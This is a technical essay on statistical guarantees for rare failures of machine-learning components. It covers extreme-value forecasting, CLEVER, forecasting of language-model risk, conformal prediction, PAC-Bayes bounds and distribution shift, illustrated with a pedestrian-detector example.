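The scale σ measures how far values typically go beyond the threshold. The tail is heavy if the shape ξ is positive, and it stops at σ/|ξ| above the threshold if ξ is negative. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The approximation requires independent draws from one distribution and a high enough threshold.

For detector B, the carmaker could measure how many seconds the car has to spare when B detects a pedestrian. Zero or less is a failure. Suppose that B completes 10,000 demands without a failure, that 100 of them leave less than one second, and that those 100 fall short of one second by 0.2 seconds on average. B's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then 1% times the share of near misses that the formula places a full second beyond the threshold. Fixing the average shortfall at 0.2 seconds sets σ for each ξ:

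| Shape ξ | B's estimated pfd | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 in 10,000 | No |
| 0.1 | 1.2 in 10,000 | No |
| 0 | 0.67 in 10,000 | Yes |
| −0.1 | 0.23 in 10,000 | Yes |
| −0.2 | 0.01 in 10,000 | Yes |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so if the best estimate is zero, the 95% interval includes every row of the table. The near misses do add information, because the zero-failure formula, which ignores them, gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the same test. But the failure probability is still uncertain by a factor of more than 100, and the near misses don't show that B meets the requirement.

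The umbrella fault would make the estimate wrong as well as uncertain, because it causes failures but no near misses. A test of 10,000 demands has a 61% chance of including no open umbrella at dusk. In the middle row, the fault would raise B's true pfd from 0.67 to 1.17 in 10,000 without changing the fit.

### Near misses and crashes

Traffic engineers use near misses because estimating a junction's crash rate from crash records can take years. An older technique estimated the number of crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses. Extreme-value methods need neither that ratio nor any crash records. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that they instead assume the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels that nobody has observed.

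In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the method to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the crossing point and another reaching it. Their estimates were within the range that the crash records supported at seven of twelve sites.

Liu and colleagues asked whether simulated near misses would work too, since a simulation can cover a junction that nobody has built yet. They simulated an hour of morning peak traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds. One simulator moved vehicles by fixed rules, and the other used a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the shortest time to collision in each near miss, and scaled the result up to a year.

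The rule-based simulator gave no usable forecasts. Its vehicles followed nearly identical paths, and their times to collision fell into clumps that a smooth tail can't describe. Earlier studies had used the same kind of simulator successfully, but only after calibrating it to recorded traffic at the junctions in question. The learned simulator did better. These are its results for four of the five junctions, in crashes per year:

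| Police records (95% range) | Forecast, average of five fits | Forecast, one fit to pooled data | Crashes in the simulator itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

When Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the forecasts, the forecasts for all five junctions were within the ranges from police records. This is a weak test, because the ranges are so wide that a flat guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have been within all five. When they pooled the five hours and fitted once, only three forecasts were within range, and the forecast for the junction in the top row fell from 1.79 to 0.01. The scaling also treats every hour of the year like the morning peak.

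The simulator's crashes were far less realistic than its near misses. It produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours at one junction, probably because its training data contained few real crashes. Extrapolating from near misses was therefore much better than counting simulated crashes.

Reviews of the field describe similar gaps. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that how well models based on a single near-miss measure performed depended on the measure. *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) lists the choice of measure and the necessary sample size among the open problems. *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* (Sayed, Haque and colleagues) reports that few studies have validated near-miss measures, and that suitable ones are lacking for vulnerable road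 users such as pedestrians. A carmaker that wanted to use seconds to spare as the measure for detector B would have to do its own validation.

### CLEVER, an early use on neural networks

Weng and colleagues used extreme-value theory in 2018 to estimate the smallest change to an image that could make a classifier give a different answer. Attack algorithms search for such changes, but if they don't find a small one, that doesn't prove none exists. A safety guarantee requires a lower bound, a size below which no change can alter the classifier's answer.

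The bound comes from limiting how fast the classifier's margin can change. The margin g is the score of the chosen class minus the score of another class. If g can't change faster than a rate L near the image, changing the image by less than g/L can't reduce g to zero. For example, if g is 2 and L is 4, the image must change by at least 0.5 for g to reach zero.

The steepest slope is hard to find in a space with thousands of dimensions. Weng and colleagues sampled 1,024 random points around the image, recorded the steepest slope among them, and repeated this 500 times. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and took its upper limit as L. They called the resulting estimate of g/L the CLEVER score.

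The reverse Weibull distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, but attacks showed that some of the scores were too high. For one ImageNet network, an attack succeeded with a smaller change than the score, which was meant to be a lower bound, on up to 25% of the images. For two others, this happened on at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the scores were usually too high by only a small amount.

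In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It is a fragile network with an added step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, so that the output changes in tiny jumps and is flat in between. The random points that CLEVER samples almost always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust even though it is as fragile as before. Nothing in CLEVER's output shows when this has happened.

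In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced such rounding steps with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. This works if the evaluator knows about the rounding, as Goodfellow had already acknowledged, but it doesn't help with flat regions that arise unnoticed, for example from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Even if the 500 maxima fit a reverse Weibull distribution well, the sample may have missed the steep regions.

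### Forecasting a language model's riskiest request

A language model with random outputs has a natural measure of closeness to failure, the per-input failure probability p. A request with p = 0.001 will probably get a safe answer in a test, but it is closer to failure than one with p = 0.000001. (For a deterministic detector, p is always 0 or 1, which is why B needs a measure such as seconds to spare.) Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast the riskiest of many future requests from a much smaller test. Using natural logarithms, the method has four steps:

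1. Estimate p for each of m test requests, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line.
2. Rank the scores. About i in every m + 1 requests should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log(share of requests that score higher) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative.
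4. Extend the line to the score that one request in n exceeds. That share is 1/n, so the forecast is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose that the 1-in-100 request has p = 0.0001 and the 1-in-1,000 request has p = 0.001. For simplicity, these two points alone determine the line, with a ≈ −8.00 and b ≈ −22.4:

| One request in | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
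| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests adds 0.288 to the score, which multiplies −log p by three-quarters. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore have roughly a 2% chance of a harmful answer on each try, although no request in a test of 1,000 had more than about a 0.1% chance. The paper's printed formula mistakenly has −b instead of +b, which would change this forecast to about 99%.

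The pfd averages p over all requests, so it differs from the forecast for the riskiest request. If the line in the example holds, the riskiest 1% of requests add about 5 in a million to the pfd, and less than a tenth of that comes from requests rarer than 1 in 100,000. The riskiest request matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic or when an attacker can repeat the request.

A straight line is right only if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, and the theorem allows two other families. Jones and colleagues justify the choice by analogy. The logarithm of a language model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training, and searching through more requests may work similarly. They present this as intuition, so the line has to be judged by how well it predicts.

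### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most of the tests, p was the probability that the model under test would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run to calculate. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

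For the riskiest request, the line's mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the mean cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The mean error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 requests to 1,000.

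The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. An assessor needs an upper limit that is too low at most 5% of the time, and the method doesn't provide one. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

They also forecast two quantities closer to a failure rate. For the share of requests with p above a chosen threshold, the mean error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. For the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the requests, the mean error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

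One fixed sentence doesn't represent all harmful answers well, so the researchers ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for keywords that indicate harm. In that test, the mean error for the riskiest request was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably because the highest probabilities were already large. Sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute, which the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues would reduce.

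In all these tests, the future requests came from the same source as the test requests, and the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. A popular chatbot receives billions of requests, so a forecast for it would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

### Why a forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the error of this method mathematically. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails and large for others, they found that

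forecast − true highest score = noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

*Noise* comes from fitting a line to ten random scores. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. With ten scores, noise makes forecasts too high on average. This is because the highest score in a sample tends to be rarer than its rank suggests, so the forecast rises too quickly. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

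The tail's curvature depends on the model. A forecast that assumes an exponential tail is too high if the actual tail thins out faster, and too low if it thins out more slowly. A generalised Pareto fit can reduce this error because its shape can vary.

Kinds of input missing from the test always lower the forecast. Suppose that one request in 20,000 is of an unusual and very risky kind. If a component is tested on 1,000 requests and then handles 100,000 in use, there is a 94% chance that this kind is absent from the test but appears in use. No method that uses only the test scores helps here, including a generalised Pareto fit, because scores on common requests may contain no information about the rare kind.

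Schwarzer and Niekum then measured the forecast error on 85,601 real prompts labelled "toxic" in the WildChat collection. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts at a time for eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecasts for all eleven models were too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

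Forty-four prompts is a small test, and the size of a test can affect whether forecasts are too high or too low. A separate analysis of one small model used a similar score and a larger set of flagged conversations. Its forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of reply length were too high at all three sizes, probably because the highest values were close to an upper limit that the line didn't account for. An assessor can't correct for this bias because its direction changes with the score and the sample size.

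### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This training can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk.

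They tested it on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a simulated agent that had to avoid traps on a grid. In both tests, they added rare, risky inputs that the small test set usually missed. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became:

| Test | Training only to reduce risk | Training to be forecastable |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Less than 6 | About 60 |
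| Grid | 15 | 14 |
| Grid, after recalibrating the forecasts | 26 | 52 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about 8 times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it less than 4 times smaller. On the grid, the method beat ordinary training only after recalibration. It also made both systems safer. In a follow-up test, this benefit did not come from delaying leaks until later in the reply. In 8,064 sampled replies, a 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times before training and never afterwards.

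The first attempts at training with real toxic prompts broke the models, which then answered most ordinary questions with asterisks. A version that limits how far training can move the scores kept 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and their main tests used artificial inputs. They also warn that training may lower a model's measured risk without making the model safer, so an assessor should check it with measurements not used in training. The training needs large sets of scored inputs that include the rare kinds. To make B's umbrella failures forecastable, the carmaker would need pictures of people with open umbrellas at dusk, which it could use to test for the fault directly.

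## What does a conformal guarantee say about the probability of failure?

Unlike extreme-value theory, conformal prediction doesn't have to assume a shape for the tail. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s, and it works with any model, good or bad. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%.

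Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. If α is the probability of missing the right answer that the user will accept, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
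2. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, and calculate the score of the right answer in each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, put every answer that scores no higher than the threshold into the prediction set.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and α is 20%. The threshold is then the eighth-lowest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the nine scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.60, and the set contains every answer to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 40%. If the classifier rates an image as 50% pedestrian, 42% cyclist and 8% empty road, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". If it rates an image as 95% empty road, the set is just "empty road".

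The guarantee follows from ranking the score of the new case's right answer among the nine calibration scores. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of landing in each of the ten places (ignoring ties). The set misses the right answer only if the new score is above the eighth-lowest calibration score, which puts it in ninth or tenth place. The chance of that is 2 in 10, or 20%. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how its scores are distributed.

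### What the probability refers to

The 20% is the chance that the set misses the right answer, not the chance that the classifier's first choice is wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then large and useless. A detector that has learned nothing can have 99.99% coverage, because the detector's quality affects the size of the sets and not their coverage.

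High coverage over all images doesn't guarantee high coverage on images with pedestrians. If 1% of images show a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, a prediction set that always contains only "clear road" has 99% coverage but misses every pedestrian. Calibrating separately for each correct answer fixes this. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this approach for a monitor whose set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The monitor should raise an alarm whenever the set contains "unsafe", even if it also contains "safe".

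The carmaker could calibrate detector B on demands alone. The score for each demand might be 1 minus the highest confidence that B reaches while there is still time to brake. The threshold then corresponds to a confidence level, and the car has to brake whenever B reaches that level. With this rule, the set misses the right answer exactly when the detector fails on the demand, so α limits the average probability of failure on demand (pfd). This limit applies to B with the new threshold and braking rule, not to B as the benchmark tested it. If the car brakes only when B gives a pedestrian higher confidence than a clear road, the guarantee no longer limits how often the car fails to brake.

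Braking on every set that contains "pedestrian" can make the car unusable. Suppose B was at most 3% confident about one pedestrian in the calibration data, and the threshold has to be low enough to include this person. If B is also at least 3% confident that it sees a pedestrian in one in 500 images of empty road, and the camera takes ten images a second, the car will brake needlessly about every 50 seconds.

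### An average over people and conditions

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second, coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

Similarly, all of B's misses could happen at night. If 10% of demands occur at night, an overall miss rate of 1 in 10,000 allows a rate of 1 in 1,000 at night. People with open umbrellas at dusk account for 1 demand in 20,000, so B could miss every one of them, and those misses would amount to only half the allowed overall rate.

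Conditional coverage would extend the guarantee to every individual input, but no method can achieve this in general without further assumptions. The carmaker can instead calibrate separately for groups it can name, such as day and night. Each of these groups then has its own guarantee but needs its own full-sized calibration set, and groups that nobody thought to name get no guarantee of their own.

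### The cost of 1 in 10,000

In the example with nine cases, lowering α to 5% would put the threshold at the tenth score, but there are only nine. A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. For B, this means the car would always brake. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, but their example uses an α of 10%, where 1,000 cases typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

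Even 9,999 cases only guarantee the average over many possible calibration sets, and the carmaker has one. For a single calibration set, the coverage may be higher or lower than promised. If the scores are independent draws without ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 9,999 cases and an α of 1 in 10,000, l is 1 and the distribution is Beta(n, 1). The threshold is then the highest calibration score, and

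P(miss rate > p) = (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the chance that none of the n calibration cases is among the worst-scoring fraction p of all cases. If the threshold is always the highest calibration score, the results are:

| Calibration cases | Average miss rate | Chance that the miss rate is above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 14% |
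| 29,956 | 0.33 in 10,000 | 5% |

With 9,999 cases, the carmaker would have a 37% chance of getting a threshold that breaks the requirement. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives too little coverage.

Getting 95% confidence from a single calibration set takes 29,956 cases, the same number as the failure-free test. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the general condition as (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. A lower threshold, with some calibration scores above it, takes more cases, just as a test with failures takes more demands. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022)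 shows that split conformal prediction is a version of Wilks's classical tolerance limits.

Calibration has an advantage over a plain test of the same size, which even a detector twice as good as required usually fails. Calibration moves the threshold until the calibration demands contain no misses, so the carmaker always gets a threshold that meets the requirement with 95% confidence, though the car may brake constantly at that threshold. The guarantee also covers faults that never appeared in the calibration data, such as the umbrella fault, because the formula counts misses of every kind. Importance sampling and fitted tails don't protect against such unseen faults.

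Its weak point is its sensitivity to labelling errors. If an annotator marks a shadow as a pedestrian and B correctly detects no pedestrian, that case gets the highest possible score. When the threshold is the highest score among 30,000 demands, one such mistake makes the car brake for everything.

Pasche and colleagues developed a method that can use fewer than 1/α − 1 cases. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest calibration scores and extrapolate to a threshold beyond the data. To allow for error in the fit, they set the threshold at an upper confidence limit for a high quantile of the scores. They divide α between the chance that this limit is too low and the chance that a new score exceeds the true quantile. For an α of 1 in 10,000, the threshold could be a 99.995% confidence limit on the score that 1 case in 20,000 exceeds. The method gave useful intervals for flood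 forecasting, where ordinary conformal intervals were infinite or too narrow. But it again assumes a shape for the tail, so for B it would lose the protection against unseen faults.

### Conformal risk control

Some errors are a matter of degree, such as missing two of the five people in an image. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to limit the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. If a larger setting λ means more caution and M is the largest possible loss, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

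n/(n + 1) × average calibration loss + M/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If every loss is 0 or 1, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. It needs no fewer calibration cases than ordinary conformal prediction when failures are rare. With M = 1 and no losses in calibration, a limit of 1 in 10,000 still requires 9,999 cases.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a network that outlines polyps (growths) in images of the gut. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed, the network missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. That average could be the same whether the network misses the edge of every polyp or misses one in ten completely, though the second would be much worse for patients. A limit on the average loss is a limit on the probability of failure only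 if the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The guarantee requires that the loss never increase with caution. Without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to M. A loss that counted all crashes might break the condition, because a car that brakes more readily hits fewer pedestrians but may cause more rear-end collisions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker condition, the stability of the calibration procedure, is enough for a guarantee.

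In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how many false alarms come with such a guarantee. They calibrated the confidence threshold of a fixed YOLOv8x object detector so that it would miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image. This calibration is the first step of a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025).

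On driving images from the BDD100K dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought misses back to 20% or less, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. There were fewer false alarms on DAWN, a smaller collection of images in fog, rain, snow and sand. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses there at about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, while a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog.

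The 20% limit is 2,000 times the rate that the braking requirement allows. No threshold could get this detector close to the requirement, because calibration can't recover objects that a detector never proposes. Even at the lowest confidence that Taylor and colleagues recorded, the detector proposed no matching box for 11–18% of the objects. Like Herd and colleagues' miss rates, these figures aren't pfds.

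### A robot that allows for its detector's errors

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) connects a conformal guarantee to safe actions. A four-legged robot had to cross an 8-by-8-metre room without hitting any chairs, using a pretrained network that draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles. The team enlarged every box by a fixed margin, and a planner kept the robot in space identified as free. If the enlarged boxes contain the chairs and the chairs don't move, the robot will not hit them.

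Images from the same room are not independent, so Dixit and colleagues treated each room as one calibration case. They simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs. For each room, they found the smallest margin at which the boxes contained every visible chair at all 2,000 sampled positions. The margin had to work at every position because changing it changes the robot's route and therefore what its camera sees. Cherenson and Panagou deal with the same feedback in teams of robots by calculating how much a new margin could raise the scores and adding that amount to the threshold.

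The goal was to be 99% confident, for this calibration set, that the robot would be safe in at least 85% of new rooms. That required a margin of 0.75 metres. With that margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. A comparison method that averaged over positions used a margin of 0.05 metres, and its robot collided in 14% of rooms.

The robot was safe in 27 of 30 real rooms, while the comparison method led to a collision in half. Three unsafe runs out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, so the real trials alone don't confirm the 85%. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones, so they were not strictly exchangeable with the calibration rooms.

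A smaller calibration set made the robot more cautious and less likely to reach its goal. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 rooms to fine-tune the network and 200 to calibrate it, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%. Raising the target from 85% to 99.99% of rooms, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 calibration rooms, and the margin would have to be the largest that any of them required. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, so the guarantee does not cover moving obstacles such as pedestrians.

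### Predicting failures with a PAC-Bayes bound

Conformal calibration adjusts one threshold. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can give a guarantee for a whole neural network trained on the same data that supports the guarantee. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) used it in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* to train networks that warn when a robot is about to fail. The theory applies to a probability distribution over networks, from which the user draws one at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

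true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training moved this distribution from a starting distribution that did not depend on those N environments. The guarantee becomes weaker as the network adapts more to its training data.

In one task, a drone flew among obstacles, and a warning made it stop and land. In the other, a robot arm picked up mugs. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments for the drone's bound and 5,000 for the arm's, plus as many again to train the starting distribution. An error is either a missed failure or a false alarm:

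| Task | Robot's failure rate without warnings | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

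The bounds held in simulation and were only a few percentage points above the measured error. On hardware, the middle controller's error rate of 13.3% slightly exceeded its bound, which could be chance or a difference between simulated and real camera images. The drone's predictor caught all 11 crashes that would have happened in the real trials, but 11 cases are only enough to support a catch rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence.

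Farid and colleagues preferred PAC-Bayes to conformal prediction because its guarantee holds with high probability for the dataset the designer has. In a small demonstration, conformal predictors met a 5% error target on average, but many exceeded it individually. The calibration-set guarantee that Dixit and colleagues used removes this objection for a single threshold.

Both approaches work poorly when failures are rare. If a robot fails once in 10,000 runs, a predictor that never gives a warning is wrong only once in 10,000 runs, yet it is useless. Farid and colleagues therefore derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, but the bound on missed failures requires enough examples of failure. They acknowledge that meaningful guarantees are hard to obtain for a controller that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

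The square root in the bound greatly increases the number of environments needed to show a very low error rate. Even with no training errors and a KL of zero, bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 690 million environments. Tighter PAC-Bayes bounds exist, but they still need at least the 30,000 cases of a failure-free test, because they must also hold for a network that doesn't change during training.

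## What happens to these numbers when deployment differs from testing?

A conformal guarantee holds only if calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable. Similarly, a failure-free test of 30,000 demands supports a limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) only for the mix of demands in the test. A car sold in another country or driven in another season may meet a different mix. This change in the mix is called distribution shift, and it can change detector B's pfd.

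Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift:

| What changes | What has to stay the same | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | The right answer for each input | Weight test results by how much more often each input occurs in use |
| The mix of true answers (label shift) | What inputs with each answer look like | Weight test results by how much more often each answer occurs in use |
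| The relation between inputs and answers (concept shift) | Nothing that the old labels can supply | Relabel old data or collect new data |

If more people walk at night, the mix of inputs changes. If the car drives near more schools, a larger share of pedestrians are children, but children look the same as they did in the test. If the carmaker installs B in a heavy van that needs more room to stop, the relation between the image and the correct response changes. An image of a pedestrian 30 metres away may then require immediate braking, whereas the right response in the car was to wait.

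Unlabelled images from the deployment site can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the right answers have changed with them. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on judgement when choosing a correction.

### Reweighting an old test

The carmaker can also use the density ratios that serve as weights in importance sampling to adapt a test it has already run. It must know these ratios, and every demand on which B could fail in use must have had some chance of appearing in the test.

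Suppose that 10% of B's 30,000 test demands were at night, and that the figure in a northern country is 40%. Night demands then have a weight of 4 and day demands a weight of 2/3. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. If wᵢ is the weight of test demand i, the effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 30,000² / 60,000, or 15,000. If B had no failures, that would suggest an upper limit of 2 in 10,000. The correct limit is twice as high, because all of B's undiscovered failures could occur at night, where it has passed only 3,000 demands. Those demands support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at night, which amounts to 4 in 10,000 overall. The effective sample size describes the loss of precision when failures are spread evenly, but after a test without failures the largest weight matters more.

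Under label shift, the carmaker needs only one weight for each true answer. Suppose B misses 5 in 100,000 adults and 30 in 100,000 children. If 10% of pedestrians are children, B's pfd is 7.5 in 100,000. If 30% are, it rises to 12.5 in 100,000, and B no longer meets the requirement.

The carmaker can estimate the new share of children without labelling any new images, provided B also reports whether it sees an adult or a child. Suppose that in testing B called 90% of children and 5% of adults "child". If it calls 30.5% of pedestrians "child" in the new town, the true share s satisfies

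0.305 = 0.90s + 0.05(1 − s)

so s is 30%. But if children in the new town wear bulky winter coats and look more like adults, the 90% no longer applies and the estimate is wrong.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to covariate shift in 2019. Their version counts each calibration score in proportion to its weight and assigns the new case's weight to an infinitely high score. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores and an accepted miss rate of 20%, the threshold was the eighth score, 0.60. Suppose the case with the highest score, 0.90, has a weight of 3 and every other case, including the new one, has a weight of 1. The eight lowest scores then hold only 8/12 of the total weight, or 67%, short of the required 80%, so the threshold rises to 0.90.

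Large weights also increase the number of calibration cases needed. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a night-time pedestrian with a weight of 4 requires about 40,000 calibration cases instead of 9,999.

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens without any correction. They calibrated several networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs for 90% coverage, then kept the same threshold for other images. The table gives the coverage of the simplest method for an older convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B:

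| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Changed brightness | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| Motion blur | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renderings | 50.4% | 58.1% |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 2.9% | 48.6% |

Even on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt to match the original, coverage ranged from 77% to 90%, depending on the network and method. When the target was 99%, ResNet-50's coverage on the rebuilt set was 97%, so it missed about three times as often as the target allowed. The braking requirement is a hundred times stricter than that target. Another method kept 98% coverage on low-contrast images with one network, but its prediction sets contained 216 of the 1,000 classes on average.

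Coverage can depend heavily on the mix of true answers. In one collection of plant photographs, it was about 90% overall, but the average of the per-species coverages was only 46% to 74%. Overall coverage would fall to those figures if every species became equally common and looked the same as before.

Recalibration is the simplest remedy. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that a new calibration set of 1,000 images restored coverage on tissue images from a shifted source. For B, a calibration set large enough for 95% confidence would again need about 30,000 demands from the new place.

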